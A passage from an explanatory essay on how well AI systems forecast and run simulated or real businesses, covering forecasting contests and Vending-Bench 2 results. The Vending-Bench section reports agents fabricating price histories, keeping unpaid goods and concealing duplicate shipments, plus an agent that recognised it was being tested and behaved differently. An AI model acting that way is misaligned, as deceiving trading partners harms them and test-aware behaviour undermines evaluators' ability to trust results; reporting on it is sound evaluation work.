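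AI appears to have done better in other contests. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the summer's Metaculus Cup. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute acknowledges that it extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

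A high forecasting score doesn't always show original insight, because entrants can sometimes copy the crowd. ForecastBench, for example, gives them the current prediction-market price for some questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 forecasters, found that 442 did worse than the price they were given and that none reliably beat it, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't reliably beat it either. In a test on 400 past questions, *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* found that only one AI method, its own, significantly outperformed a simple rule of copying the crowd or the historical frequency. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that tests on past questions can also overstate AI's skill, because the answers may leak.

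A crowd price that nobody can reliably beat could mean that prediction is near its ceiling, or that the price already contains the work of the best human and AI forecasters. Human records suggest that skill can considerably extend how far ahead people can forecast. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

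Planners also need conditional forecasts, such as what would happen if a town built the reservoir. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on these questions about a year earlier, and experts still considered them weaker than top superforecasters. Nobody has yet tested AI forecasts over decades. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

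None of these contests can show how accurately a superintelligence could forecast, because the best current systems only roughly match the best human forecasters. Researchers could learn more by comparing successive AI models with a simple baseline at different time horizons. If Barak and Edelman are right, new models should keep improving on questions about the next month but barely beat the baseline on questions about the next decade.

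### Agents that run a business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an AI agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business, so the agent needs a backup plan. These are average final balances from the *Vending-Bench 2* page and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, both from September 2026.

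| Model | Average final balance (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0 |

The best agents kept working steadily all year and bought at good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. This looks more like adapting well than predicting far ahead. But some of the profit came from dishonesty. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. A real supplier might sue or warn others.

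An agent that knows it is in a simulation may also behave differently. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had come twelfth after recognising the test and recalling details of the paper about it. It suspected that failed suppliers were traps and complaints were exam questions, and it placed only small orders, so it never qualified for wholesale prices. The agent was right that its world was artificial but did worse than agents that just ran the business, though the report doesn't establish that suspicion caused the poor result.

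AI agents running real businesses have had mixed results. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a kiosk that an earlier Claude model ran at the Wall Street Journal with $1,000. The model bought a PlayStation, wine and a live fish, and lost the money. In 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered its busy first two weeks. Those two weeks are weak evidence of good management, because customers may have come to see a café run by an AI.

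Mistakes in running a vending machine are also easy to correct. An agent that orders too much lemonade can order less next week, whereas a government that builds a dam in the wrong valley can't move it. Even so, the agents earn far less than they could. When Andon Labs released the test, it estimated that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in a year, about four times what GPT-6 Astra made.

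Andon Labs could measure the value of foresight by telling some agents each month's demand and supplier failures in advance. If GPT-6 Astra then earned only $16,000, most of its shortfall would come from something else, such as poor bargaining. If it earned $40,000, better prediction would be worth a great deal to it. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether foresight becomes less valuable as agents become more capable. The results would still be weak evidence about a planner powerful enough to change the market it was trying to predict.
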